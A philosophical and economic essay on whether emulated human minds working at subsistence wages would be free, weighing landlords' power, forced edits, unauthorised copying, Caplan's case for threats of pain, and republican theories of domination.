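An agent would want payment. *Unraveling the Market Structure Behind International Migration*, from Columbia University's CDEP research centre, gives a preliminary estimate that the brokers who find jobs for migrants in the Emirates take 25 per cent of what a migrant earns over two years. Many migrants arrive in debt for these fees. An emulation paid 102 couldn't afford a quarter of her earnings, because she would have only 76.5 left towards a running cost of 100. The most she could offer is 2. That might be enough if one search could place a thousand copies in similar jobs, but the agent might prefer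 to spend his time on someone else if she was the only one who needed a job.

Small savings would help her a lot. If she had put aside 1 per cent of a year's running cost, she could afford about 88 hours awake. With a friend or a timer to wake her for an hour each week, she could look for work herself for well over a year.

Paused workers would also make it easier to replace those who still had jobs. When humans lose their jobs, some eventually move away, retrain or die, which leaves employers with fewer people to choose from. Paused emulations could wait in storage for decades at almost no cost, and an employer could wake one in the time it takes to load her. Each would have reason to accept any offer that covered her running cost and gave her a life she found worth having, so an employer with many in storage would have little reason to worry that anyone might quit.

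### The landlord who can take everything

The lawyer needs hardware whichever employer she works for, and so does an emulation who has slowed down or retired. The landlord who rents it to her is therefore in a stronger position than any employer, since he could charge her almost everything she earned and she would have to pay or stop running. On this view, the right to quit protects her from her employer but not from her landlord, who could charge just as much if she changed jobs.

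The objection also applies when wages are high. Suppose an emulated worker earns 300 and pays 50 for energy and cooling. The city's only landlord could raise her rent to almost 250. Her running cost would then be nearly 300, leaving her at subsistence. Copying can have the same effect by pushing her wage down to her running cost.

Cohen made a related argument about human workers in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995). He observes that the law no longer obliges anyone to work for anyone else, so "everyone is entitled to work for no one". But only people with property can use this right. He thinks the others are "forced to work for some or other person or group", even though no particular employer can compel them.

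Cohen denies that workers are free as a group just because some poor workers save up, open a shop and stop being employees, and others could do the same. He accepts that individuals may be free to do this. *Does collective unfreedom matter?* retells his best-known illustration, in which ten prisoners are each free to walk out until one of them does, which locks the other nine in. Only one can ever escape. This is a problem for measuring a society's freedom by adding up the freedom of its members, because before anyone leaves, all ten count as free to leave.

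Owning hardware could be such an exit for emulations. A lucky worker might buy her own machine and stop paying rent, and as long as few others tried, any one of them could say she was free to do it. If they all tried at once and hardware was scarce, its price would rise until most of them couldn't afford it. Copying makes matters worse, because when one of ten lawyers buys her way out of renting, someone can copy another lawyer to take her place. Ten lawyers would still be renting, whereas only nine prisoners remain in Cohen's cell after one leaves.

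Cohen's argument shows that emulations as a group might have to rent from somebody, but not that they would have to pay whatever a landlord asked. People dying of thirst would give up everything they own for water, but water is cheap where several sellers have plenty of it. If many landlords have spare machines and tenants can move, a landlord who charges more than his costs will lose tenants to one who charges less, and an empty machine earns him nothing. In an economy growing as fast as Hanson expects, factories would also make new hardware very quickly. Under those conditions the lawyer would pay 50 for her hardware, whatever her work sold for. She might not keep the difference for long, because cheap hardware would encourage other people to make more lawyers.

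This reply fails if hardware is scarce. If tenants want more machines than exist, even a thousand competing landlords can charge high rents, because each can fill all his machines at the higher price. The reply can also fail if the lawyer needs to be in a particular place. Hanson calculates that ems running at a thousand times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. If that distance shrinks in proportion to speed, ems at a million times human speed would have to be within about 15 metres, and one landlord could well own all the hardware that close to her colleagues. Landlords could also agree on a price, as employers sometimes do.

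If an emulated worker spent her whole income renting the hardware she runs on, its owner might not care which firm she worked for. She could then still leave a manager who insulted her, though she would be no richer for it. She would lose even that freedom if her employer also owned her hardware. Employers in the Emirates generally house their migrant workers, so a worker who quits may also have to find a new home. An employer who owned an emulation's hardware could delay her departure by not releasing her mind.

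She could protect herself by keeping her archive copies with someone else. If her employer refused to let her go, a new landlord could start her from the latest copy, and she would lose about five minutes. But the version of her that tried to leave would still be in her old employer's building, and would remember wanting to quit.

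## Refusing edits, unwanted copies and threats of pain

An employer who holds an emulation's mind on his own machines could do worse things to her than delay her departure. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes a warning from Anders Sandberg, an early writer on the ethics of emulation, that anyone with access to the system can erase or change an emulated person, or copy her without leaving a trace. The right to keep a surplus is worth at most the surplus, so a lawyer who earns 102 a year and costs 100 to run can lose at most 2 a year to someone who takes her spare money. The value of a legal right to refuse edits and copies isn't capped in this way, because what someone can do to her mind doesn't depend on what she earns. An hour of pain runs on the same hardware as an hour of drafting contracts and costs about 0.01, and it hurts as much whether her work sells for 102 or 400.

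Chomanski counts a person as vulnerable to another if she needs something that only he can supply and he is free to withhold it. She is less vulnerable if she needs it less, if more people could supply it, or if something limits his discretion. An emulated worker is therefore less vulnerable over wages when more employers could hire her. Having more employers doesn't protect her from edits, because she needs everyone with access to her mind to leave it alone, and each additional person with access is one more who might not. For that she has to rely on limits to their discretion, such as a right to refuse edits.

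### Caplan's case for threats

Hanson and Caplan argued on their blogs in the summer of 2016 about pain as a motivator. Hanson had written in *The Age of Em* that employers today hardly ever punish workers with pain, which suggests that it is a poor motivator in advanced jobs. Caplan (2016) replied that employers avoid it because their workers would quit. If he is right, the rarity of such punishment is due to workers' right to quit and isn't evidence of how people would work if they couldn't leave.

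Caplan then has to explain why owners of human slaves, who could use pain freely, often gave artisans and city slaves some latitude. He thinks this was because the owners didn't know how much these slaves could produce. On Econlib, he imagines an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output and then has to kill 90 per cent of his slaves. A high quota punishes slaves who are already doing their best, and a low one lets the more able slaves do less than they could, so an owner who doesn't know which slaves are which may do better with rewards.

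An owner of emulations could find out what they were capable of. In July 2016 Caplan set out his argument in five steps:

1. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so their legal systems wouldn't either.
2. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would choose out of self-interest, and slavery would be one of the options.
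3. Apart from such barriers, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is imperfect information about their ability.
4. Copying supplies the information. An owner makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives to excel, and sees what they achieve. He then threatens all the other copies with horrible pain if they do less.
5. Humans would stay in control, because treating ems well would cost more as the em economy grew, and ems bred for docility would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

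Testing 36 copies for a month would cost only 300, or 0.03 per worker if the owner later uses ten thousand of them. He would also learn more than he could from any test on humans, because each worker starts out with exactly the abilities of the copies he tested. Those copies might try to protect the later ones by holding back, as Russian serfs seem to have done, but each could save her own life by doing slightly better than the rest. They also might not know they were being tested, since Hanson expects ems to spend some time in simulations they can't distinguish from reality.

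### How well fear would work on a lawyer

Hanson argues on Econlib that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Employers who want people to think carefully, take the initiative or persuade others mostly motivate them in other ways. He thinks the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people in the world today, whom nobody motivates with torture. He also thinks debt would be incentive enough. A worker who owes a fixed sum keeps whatever she earns beyond it, so she gains from working well. At subsistence wages, though, she would also know that she might stop running if she missed her payments, so she would still be afraid.

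Caplan objects that research on motivation has studied workers who were free to quit. His evidence about people who weren't free is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists feared execution if they failed and produced a bomb quickly. This is a single case, and nobody knows how fast they would have worked without the fear. (The physicists at Los Alamos could resign, and they had a bomb four years earlier.)

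Hanson names no study of skilled workers who couldn't quit, and his quick review of research on slavery contains errors. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, points out that the review puts slaves at about 10 per cent of the American South's population, when they made up at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hansen also doubts Hanson's suggestion that one reason planters didn't turn their slaves into debtors may be that credit markets failed. Historians have described well-developed credit markets in the South. But that credit went to people buying slaves, and a slave who wanted to buy herself may still have found no lender.

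A reader of Caplan's blog offers a small piece of evidence for Hanson's side. The reader once employed a prisoner on work release, who couldn't risk disagreeing with him because any complaint would have sent the man back to prison. The man was more productive later, when he worked for the same employer as a free man.

It is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a problem that test copies wouldn't solve. A lawyer who fears pain has reason to hide her mistakes and to keep quiet when a clause her owner wants is illegal. Her owner might know exactly how many contracts she can draft in a week but not which ones will fail in court five years later.

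Another reader argues that slaves should produce at least as much as free workers, because an owner can offer every reward that an employer can and use threats as well. That would follow if slaves could trust their owner's promises, but an owner can take back any reward and raise the quota as soon as a slave meets it. The same bonus motivates a worker more when it comes from an employer she can sue or leave.

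Caplan is therefore wrong that ignorance of ability is the only selfish reason to treat workers well. His test could still make threats effective in some jobs. McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, thinks owners would have such good information only if tasks stayed fairly uniform over long periods. He calculates that a human owner who checked on his workers once a day would see an ordinary em about once every three or four years of her life. He compares this to sending sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. The owner could appoint ems to watch the others. McCluskey expects em managers to feel empathy for their workers, but Caplan notes that slave owners chose overseers for their lack of sympathy, and an owner of ems could do the same.

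Hanson's forecast that many em tasks will take only about an hour also supports Caplan's argument. If tasks are that short, an owner can check a worker by giving another copy the same task and comparing the results. Checking one task in fifty this way would add 2 per cent to the owner's hardware costs. Threats might then be profitable for short tasks that someone can judge at once, such as drafting standard clauses. They would be much less likely to be profitable for negotiating a merger.

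Caplan would have owners choose docile minds rather than spend money frightening defiant ones. Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would be such a priority only if em rebellions were frequent and very costly. Extreme docility also seems ill-suited to work that needs creativity or initiative, so he thinks free workers would have the advantage either way. At subsistence wages, even a small loss of initiative would matter. Suppose an owner's lawyers were docile enough to need no spending on enforcement, but produced 2 per cent less than free ones. Their work would sell for just under 100, and he would lose money.

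Employers of merger lawyers would therefore lose very little from a law against threatening workers with pain. Lawyers who draft standard clauses would need the law more, and their employers would have more reason to evade it.

### An edit worth five per cent

An owner could also try to edit a worker's mind directly. Suppose one of the useful tweaks that Hanson expects makes a contract lawyer produce 5 per cent more by dulling her interest in everything else while she works. Two self-owned copies of the lawyer receive an offer of the tweak, and one accepts while the other refuses.

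At first, refusing the edit doesn't lower a lawyer's pay. A unit of work still sells for 102, so the unedited lawyer earns 102, while an edited copy of her produces 1.05 units and earns 107.1. The higher pay then attracts more edited copies, until the price of a unit falls to about 97.1 and an edited lawyer earns 102 again. The unedited lawyer now earns 97.1 but owes 100, so she can't pay for her hardware. The edit has made no lawyer richer, and customers pay less for contracts.

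Let *w* be a worker's pay before the edit, *c* her running cost and *g* the fraction by which the edit raises output. If competition brings edited workers' pay back to *w*, a worker can refuse and still cover her costs as long as

*w*/(1 + *g*) ≥ *c*.

A lawyer who earns 102 can refuse an edit worth up to 2 per cent, and one who earns 150 can refuse an edit worth up to 50 per cent. But small edits add up. If each raises output by half a per cent, the lawyer on 102 can refuse three, but refusing a fourth would push her earnings below her running cost.

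She could also make up the difference by working longer. At the new price she needs about 3 per cent more output, or roughly 21 extra minutes in a twelve-hour day. But if competition has already pushed everyone to work as long as they usefully can, she cannot add those minutes.

On subsistence pay, then, a worker could seldom refuse a valuable edit and keep her job. The right to refuse would still have some value, because losing her job is only one of the things that could happen to her.

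**The owner edits her by force.** A firm that owned both lawyers could edit them even if they refused, but it would first have to find an edit that worked. Hanson's 1994 essay mentions combining crude methods, such as drugs or even torture, with rerunning experiments from identical starting points. He doesn't advocate this, but thinks someone would do it if it worked. Testing a hundred versions of an edit for a week, each on its own copy, would cost the firm about 192. If one version worked and the firm used it on a thousand lawyers, their extra output would be worth 5,100 a year at the original price. The experiment would be profitable even if the other ninety-nine copies spent the week confused or in agony.

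A right to refuse edits would stop this, however poor the lawyers were. Researchers would have to look for volunteers, who could ask what had happened to earlier volunteers and insist on being able to stop.

The twin who accepted the edit did so because she might otherwise have been out of work. Her agreement is evidence that she preferred the edit to unemployment, but not that it did her any good, since she would have earned the same 102 if nobody had accepted it. Even if both lawyers had refused, somebody else in the trade would have agreed.

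In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent, if it can give it. But they doubt that consent is reliably sufficient, even from AIs as capable as human adults. Someone might engineer the consent, or one unusually compliant individual might copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" because employers want such compliant workers. The edited twin's case is similar, because even if she agrees sincerely, her copies set the terms on which everyone else in the trade has to work.

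Her right to refuse still gives her options an owned lawyer lacks. Suppose two edits each add 5 per cent, one by steadying her attention and the other by making her stop missing her husband. The employer gains the same from either, so she can choose the first. She can talk to a copy who has already had the edit and see how much that copy still resembles her. She can also require someone to keep a version of her from just before the edit, in case she regrets it.

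It also matters that she decides before the edit, while she still has the values it might change. Her contentment afterwards would be weak evidence that she had chosen well, because an edit that made her more compliant might also make her approve of it. But if the only edit available is the one that affects her marriage, she can refuse it only by losing her job.

**She stays unedited and loses her job.** The twin who refused no longer earns enough to run her mind. She might move to a trade where the edit gives no advantage. Otherwise she could go into storage, where a single year's surplus of 2 would pay for at least twenty thousand years.

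Speaking to Gizmodo, Sandberg asked when anyone should shut down an emulation, and whether to store it indefinitely instead. If nobody ever wakes the lawyer, storage gives her no more experience than erasure would. But she could still be woken if employers want unedited minds again or someone pays to run her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early AIs so that people can compensate them later for restrictions that safety requires now. A society that regretted pressing workers to accept edits could likewise compensate those who had refused, if it had stored them.

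Her edited twin may be more likely to help, since the twin remembers being the lawyer who is now in storage. With her surplus of 2 a year, the twin could run the unedited lawyer for about a week each year, if she still wanted to after the edit.

The right would need to cover the stored version as well. Otherwise, an owner who kept an unedited original could start her again for every new experiment, and each time she would wake up remembering that she had just objected.

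### The veto on copies

A lawyer who refuses to let anyone copy her is in a better position than one who refuses an edit. Enough other people in her trade agree to copying that the wage falls to 102 whether or not she does. A clan that controls all the copies of an exceptional worker might keep the wage up, but one ordinary lawyer can't. Her refusal doesn't make her slower than her rivals, so she can keep her job at 102. In Hanson's 1994 essay, people who don't want many copies keep their own lives, but their lineages make up a declining share of the population and of total wealth.

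The veto becomes expensive when the work depends on copying. A thousand copies of a lawyer could share the 5,000 it costs to train her, but a lawyer with no copies would have to repay 100 a year by herself over a fifty-year career, on top of her running cost. She avoids this training cost while she can use what she learned before her scan, but she would face it if her trade changed and she had to retrain.

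Refusing to make spurs would cost her even more, since Hanson estimates that these short-lived copies reduce costs by a factor of two or three. If a lawyer who refused to make them cost 100, her rivals could do the same work for 50 or less. At subsistence wages, she could probably afford to refuse long-lived copies in a trade she already knew, but not spurs in a trade that relied on them.

The veto's value to the lawyer depends partly on how she thinks of her copies. Bostrom and Shulman hold that moving an emulation from one computer to another can count as survival. If so, a copy started without her permission has as good a claim to continue the lawyer's life as she would have after an ordinary move. That copy would remember refusing and find herself on a stranger's computer. The lawyer therefore has reason to fear unauthorised copying for her own sake. Even if she regards the copy as somebody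 else, she may not want a person with her memories and attachments to live that way, and the copy would object too.

Even a self-owned worker would have to fear being copied by thieves. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, they might make millions more and torture them into working in secret. In a later blog post, *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he argues that low wages are the most robust protection against such slavery. If an em costs $10 a year and the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to run hidden slaves, and finding them might require continually inspecting every object large enough to house a computer.

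The lawyer's figures partly support him. A thief would lose 1 a year on a stolen copy whose work sells for 102, just as an owner would, but he wouldn't have to pay for her training. In a small trade where only ten copies share that expense, each has to earn an extra 10 a year, so her work sells for 112 and a thief makes 9. He would make less if he ran too many copies, but a few could be quite profitable. Specialists would therefore still need a veto that courts enforced, as would anyone whose memories were worth stealing.

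Enforcement would be difficult because a thief could keep his victims on a computer that nobody else had reason to examine. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect private hardware, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Hanson imagines police using spurs in the same way. Someone other than the victim would have to arrange and pay for the search, because a stolen copy has no money of her own and can't ask for help when the thief controls every message she sends.

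## Living at an owner's discretion

The thief who stops stealing lawyers because each one loses him 1 a year is motivated by money, as are the owners in Domar's model and in Caplan's argument. An owner who wanted something else might accept the loss, and slaveholders' writings about their own methods suggest that many of them did want something else.

### Rules that earned nothing

In a later blog post, *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson describes reading *Advice Among Masters*, a 1980 book that mostly quotes mid-1800s slave owners on managing slaves. He had thought the main harm of slavery in the American South came from owners using threats of pain to get more work out of people in simple jobs. The book gave him the impression that most threats had another purpose.

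He writes that slaves worked long hours, as did most poor European workers at the time. Owners tended to demand similar hours and effort from everyone of the same age, sex and health, even from people who could have done more. But they also imposed a vast number of rules, including when slaves got up and went to bed, whom they could marry or talk to, how they washed, what they wore and which church they went to. Few of these rules had much to do with shirking, theft or escape, and they varied a lot between owners. A standard argument against letting slaves visit neighbouring plantations was that they might learn of more lenient rules there. The usual punishment was a beating, though some owners preferred scoldings, fines or the loss of privileges.

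The other main cause of pain Hanson identifies is the overseers who managed slaves for absent or busy owners. Few overseers had a stake in the farm's profits. Overseers changed jobs often, and many owners thought a stake would tempt them to overwork the slaves for one good harvest and then leave. Overseers without a stake could still have had a reason to overwork slaves, because owners could see the size of a harvest more easily than slow damage to the slaves who picked it. Many owners insisted on approving every punishment, but others gave overseers full discretion and refused to hear complaints. Under those owners, Hanson notes, even a small fraction of overseers who beat and raped slaves could do a great deal of harm.

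One reader objected that owners who wrote about their methods were also trying to look good. The reader had also never heard former slaves name the rules as their main complaint. The reply, probably Hanson's, was that slaves resented being beaten and that the rules seem to have been the main cause of the beatings. But the evidence for this comes from what the owners wrote, and an owner might rather tell his neighbours that he had whipped a man for drinking than for picking too little cotton. The estimates that enslaved farm workers produced up to 50 per cent more are also hard to reconcile with the claim that owners cared little about effort. So the book is better evidence that owners made many pointless rules than that they seldom used pain to speed up work.

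Hanson offers two explanations for the rules. Harsh discipline may make people more useful, as people often say of the similar rules that parents, schools and armies impose. A more competitive world would then have more of it, "leading widely to effective if not official slavery". Alternatively, people who run others' lives may make too many rules and punish too harshly because they want to display their dominance, perhaps without realising it. Competition would then favour those who interfered less, and fewer people would live like slaves.

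If discipline does pay, self-owned workers would also be under pressure to accept it, as they would be to accept an edit that raised output. The more hopeful forecast doesn't cover all owners who make rules because they like dominating people, since competition removes such owners only if they have to live on what their slaves earn.

### Owners who don't need a profit

Suppose someone wants to own the contract lawyer only to order her about, and doesn't care whether she works. When her work sells for 300 a year, he has to outbid people who would put her to work, so he pays 1,970 for her. He gives up 197 a year in interest and spends another 103 on her upkeep and enforcement, so owning her costs him 300 a year. When her work sells for 102, nobody who wants a profit will bid against him, so he gets her for nothing and pays only the 103 a year. If he lets her work for eleven hours of her twelve-hour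 day and keeps one hour for himself, her earnings reduce his cost to 9.5 a year.

Nobody has evidence about who would own emulations, so what follows is an inference. Low wages would drive out owners who wanted a profit. The remaining owners would be people who enjoy frightening others, who want a companion who can't leave, or who like the prestige of ownership, a motive Domar suspected in some slave owners. There would be fewer owners, but a larger share of them would want power over someone for its own sake. Low wages, which Hanson calls the most robust protection against slavery, could well reduce the number of slaves and still make the average slave's life worse.

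Adam Smith thought that rich people would rather spend their money on other things than on supporting dependants. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson retells his account in lectures on work that appear with Macedo's *Introduction*. A feudal lord could buy little with his surplus, so he used it to feed a thousand men, who had to obey him because they lived on what he gave them. Once merchants offered him diamond buckles, he bought those instead and lost his dependants and his authority.

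But Smith's lord had to choose between buying the buckles and keeping his men, because each cost the same. In Hanson's example of hidden slaves, an em costs $10 a year, so a rich man could keep a thousand of them for about $10,000 a year and still buy the buckles.

Competition drives out firms that waste money on pointless control, but it has much less effect on people who pay for control out of other income. Yacht owners, for example, can keep boats that lose money every year because they pay for them with money earned elsewhere. Someone who spends his money on dominating people would still fall behind those who save theirs, but that might not help his victims. Suppose investments double every month when their owners reinvest all the returns, and he spends a tenth of his returns on keeping slaves. After a year, his share of total wealth would have fallen by more than half, but his fortune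 would be nearly 1,800 times as large. If hardware prices hadn't changed, he could afford to keep nearly 1,800 times as many people.

A firm that wanted only profit would have the same problem with managers that planters had with overseers, but abuse would be harder to detect. An injured field hand picked less cotton, so a careful owner had some chance of noticing. A manager with access to an emulated worker could start a second copy of her after hours, abuse that copy, and erase her. The original would know nothing about the abuse, and the firm's hardware bill would barely change. The firm could log every copy, but it would have little financial reason to pay someone to read the logs.

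### The kindly master

An owner might also be kind. Suppose the owned copy of the contract lawyer belongs to someone who gives her the same work, rest and virtual rooms as her self-owned twin has, and who would never consider hurting her. He would save money by freeing her, but perhaps he keeps her because he worries that she couldn't get through a bad year by herself.

The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian of political thought Quentin Skinner would call her unfree however well he treats her. Their view is called republicanism because it draws on ancient Rome, where the law divided free citizens from slaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes Pettit's definition, under which people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Republicans call this capacity domination, whether or not anyone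 uses it.

Republicans argue against the common view that people are free as long as others leave them alone. A slave might gradually learn to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, so that the master interferes with him less every year. If freedom is only the absence of interference, he is becoming freer by getting better at pleasing his master. Republicans think he is better off but no freer. Frederick Douglass wrote of his own time as a slave that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

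Power is arbitrary in this sense when nothing controls it, even if its holder is entirely predictable. Some republicans think well-known and reliable rules are enough to control it, while others think the people subject to the power must control it themselves. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can keep her from drinking, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is carrying out her instructions and has to answer to her. An emulation who pauses herself until wages recover, and asks a friend to wake her, gives the friend the same kind of power. An owner who pauses her dominates her, even if he wakes her on the same day the friend would have.

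On this account the twins differ even if every hour of their lives is the same. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes republican freedom as being able to look other people in the eye without fear or deference. An owned lawyer who knew her position would probably choose her words carefully around even the kindest owner, so in practice her days would differ from her twin's.

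The days are identical only if she doesn't know she is owned, or if her twin is equally careful around customers. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter will then judge the two lives equally good. But suppose the lawyer learns, at the end of a happy career, that she was owned all along. If she would have reason to mind, then something besides how her days felt mattered.

### Whether only the risk matters

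The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think they can explain what is wrong with the kindly master's power without a new idea of freedom. Carter's *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007) starts from a strict version of the view that republicans reject. On this view, other people make you unfree to do something only if they make it impossible. If your neighbour builds a wall that you can't climb, you are unfree to enter his garden. You are still free to enter if you could climb the wall with a huge effort, or if he credibly threatens to kill you for entering.

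That last case sounds absurd, but Carter has a reason for it. An offer of $10,000 not to park in a certain space will usually influence a driver more than the threat of a $10 fine. If the threat took away her freedom to park there, the offer would have to take it away too, and hardly anyone thinks that offers do this. (The murderous neighbour has still made it impossible to walk into his garden and go home alive, so his threat does close off something.)

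On Carter and Kramer's view, Moen explains, you aren't unfree merely because somebody has the power to interfere with you. They therefore need another way to explain why the kindly master's slave is unfree. According to Goldwater's *Freedom and Actual Interference* (2020), their answer is that someone is more likely to interfere with her. She may never suffer interference, but for people under domination, Carter writes, "the probability of their suffering constraints is always greater" than it would otherwise be. He means this as a fact about how the world works, not as part of the definition of freedom.

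The extra risk could be tiny for emulations that run much faster than their human owners. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each calendar year that a kind owner will die, sell his workers or turn cruel. Over a fifty-year career at human speed, the chance of this happening at least once is about 92 per cent. At a thousand times human speed, the same career takes 18 days and the chance is about a quarter of one per cent. If only risk matters, the fast worker is almost as free as her self-owned twin, at least until she retires and slows down. But an owner who ran as fast as she did would have fifty subjective years to change, as a human master would.

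Pettit replies that there is more than one way to make interference unlikely. A slave can hope for a nicer master, or people can change the law to give the master less power, which is what a republican wants. This shows which remedy Pettit prefers, but not that the fast worker has much to complain about if her owner really is safe. Carter (2008) admits in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* that his earlier criticism of republicans left an important question unclear, namely whether domination is simply a raised risk of interference or a separate thing that usually comes with one. If it is separate, a short career with a gentle owner doesn't reduce it.

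Carter also raises the opposite worry, that republicans find unfreedom everywhere. Carter (2019), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, criticizes a related theory on which the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree. Since somebody could always interfere, nobody would ever be free. For example, a technician with access to the self-owned lawyer's hardware could copy or erase her tonight. If that possibility made her unfree, both twins would be unfree, and owning herself would not have made her any freer.

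Republicans can answer that domination comes in degrees, and that the law forbids the technician to do what it allows the owner to do. But the law only makes the technician's crime less likely, so republicans seem to need probability as well, if only to say how much protection is enough. Probability still leaves out the twins' position afterwards. If the technician edits the self-owned lawyer, he has wronged her and she has a claim against him, whereas an owner who edits her twin has only used his property.

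Goldwater thinks both sides are wrong to grant that a master might never interfere. A prison cell interferes with a prisoner all day, even if he never touches the bars. If it interfered only when he tried to get out, he could free himself by sitting still. Goldwater thinks laws work the same way on people who never break them. On his view, the lawyer with the kindly master suffers interference all the time, because she is forbidden to leave even if she never tries to.

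The simplest explanation of how two identical days can differ is that the self-owned lawyer could have left and the owned one couldn't. This accounts less convincingly for the owner's power to hurt the owned lawyer, since that power doesn't remove any of her choices until he uses it or she starts to fear it. The self-owned lawyer may also be unable to afford to leave.

### Employers and landlords as masters

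Anderson argues that most American workers already live under what she calls "private government". Unlike someone who sells a loaf of bread, someone who sells her labour has to take orders from the buyer. Some employers' rules resemble those of the planters. Anderson's examples include Walmart, which bans casual remarks between employees on duty as "time theft", and the poultry company Tyson, which has kept workers from using the bathroom. Apple has made shop workers queue for up to half an hour a day, unpaid, while it searches their belongings.

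Anderson accepts that managers need some discretion, because no contract can cover everything. As Macedo summarises her argument, this doesn't explain why an employer should also have authority over what workers say, whom they sleep with or what they smoke in their own time. When American employers can dismiss workers at will, the workers in effect give up every right that the law doesn't specifically guarantee. Anderson says that denying that employers have this authority, on the grounds that workers can quit, "is like saying that Mussolini wasn't a dictator, because Italians could emigrate".

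Two commentators in Anderson's book doubt the comparison. The philosopher Niko Kolodny points out that leaving a job is generally easier than leaving a country, that people have more choice about where they work, and that voters can control employers through the law. He leaves open how much workers should still worry. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that most workers lose as much by quitting as Anderson believes. He argues that large firms generally protect their workers' dignity, partly because they want to attract and keep talented people. He adds that firms policing what employees post online are often protecting other employees from racist or sexist abuse.

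Cowen's argument would apply to an emulation with scarce skills, several possible employers and a safe archive copy. It would apply much less to one whose employer could replace her with a copy of somebody else. Anderson replies to Cowen that the respect and autonomy workers get is "roughly proportional to their market value". If so, an emulation who earns 102 and costs 100 could expect little of either.

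Even so, an employer who owned neither the lawyer nor her hardware would have narrower power over her than an owner would. He could dismiss her for wearing the wrong clothes in a virtual office, but he couldn't lawfully stop her from leaving, sell her, or change her so that she liked the dress code. But if she had no savings, dismissal might mean being paused and never woken, and to avoid that she might obey almost any rule he made.

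Republicans worry about this in human labour markets too, and many of them want the state to provide for basic needs so that nobody has to submit to an employer to live. A small guarantee for emulations would be cheap. Running the lawyer at a thousandth of human speed would cost 0.1 a year and give her nearly nine hours awake to look for work. But every new copy would have the same claim, so the guarantee might require a limit on copying.

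The lawyer's landlord has a stronger hold on her than her employer does, because her mind runs on his machines. Smith's account of the feudal lords suggests that a long lease would partly protect her. A tenant whom the lord could evict at any time had to obey him like a servant. When lords wanted higher rents, farmers agreed to pay them in return for long leases, after which they owed the lord only rent. The lawyer can offer an extra 2 a year for a secure lease, about 4 per cent on top of her hardware rent of 50.

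At a thousand times human speed, she wouldn't need a long lease, because one calendar month would cover about eighty years of her life, which is longer than her whole career. A retiree who had slowed down would experience far less time during the same lease, and would depend on the landlord's goodwill again when it ended.

A lease would protect the lawyer from eviction and sudden rent increases, but the landlord would still be physically able to read, copy or edit her, or do anything else an owner could. The law would forbid this. How much the prohibition protects her depends on whether anyone would find out if he broke it, and on what they could do to him.

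## Courts, bargaining and votes: the power to change the terms

A law against copying the lawyer's mind protects her from her landlord only if somebody can sue him for breaking it. In a 1970 book about firms and states, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied people can leave, which he called "exit", or stay and try to change what bothers them, which he called "voice". Suing the landlord would be an example of voice. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short Tufts University guide to the book, describes having neither option as a sign of oppression. An owned emulation can't leave, and she can complain only if her owner lets her.

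Leaving does little for workers when every employer is equally bad. Hirschman's 1980 article looking back on his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* discusses customers who keep switching between equally unsatisfactory suppliers. Each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them, so none learns that anything is wrong. Ten law firms whose managers all insult their staff could trade lawyers like this for years. Each firm would see only ordinary turnover, but it could learn from a complaint which manager to stop.

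Lawyers with a voice in the rules could also win things that none of them can get alone. If one lawyer alone refuses an edit that raises output by 5 per cent, she soon can't pay for her hardware. If the law forbids employers to ask for the edit, a unit of work still sells for 102, and every lawyer the law covers can keep her job without being edited. A worker on subsistence pay can't refuse alone and live on her savings, as a rich worker could, so a rule that binds her competitors may be worth more to her than to anyone richer.

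But voice takes time, and with a surplus of 2 a year, the lawyer can afford about a week awake for campaigning. If she wins, the other lawyers benefit without having spent anything, so each of them has reason to leave the campaigning to someone else. Hirschman thinks this explains much of what looks like political apathy. He also saw Americans protest eagerly after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970, as if taking part were a reward rather than a burden. Emulations copied from humans would presumably feel the same at first. But those who spent their surplus on protest would have less to spend on copies, so their share of the population might shrink. Hanson expects emulations to flatter their bosses more than people do today and to criticise them less.

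### Going to court

A worker has legal standing if a court will hear a case she brings in her own name. Copying would make some cases brought by emulations easier to prove and others nearly impossible.

Hanson warned in 1994 that someone could torture an upload without leaving direct physical evidence. In his book, he expects ems to record their lives and notes that archived copies can show what a person knew and intended. A court could wake a copy of the manager from the night in question and ask him what he was doing. But the court would need the power to copy and question people, which is the kind of power the lawyer wants protection from. A device Hanson calls a "safe" might limit the intrusion. Two short-lived copies go in, one shows the other what it knows, and only a single yes or no comes out. The lawyer could let a copy of the judge search her memories in a safe, and the judge outside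 would learn only whether her claim was true.

If a manager makes a second copy of the lawyer after hours, abuses that copy and erases her, he is the only witness left. Someone else would need the right to sue for her, much as a family can sue over a wrongful death. Her clan is the obvious candidate, and it could also afford the case. A lawsuit that cost 500 would take 250 years of the lawyer's surplus, but a thousand copies could pay for it with 0.5 each. If they all had the same contract, the ruling would help all of them.

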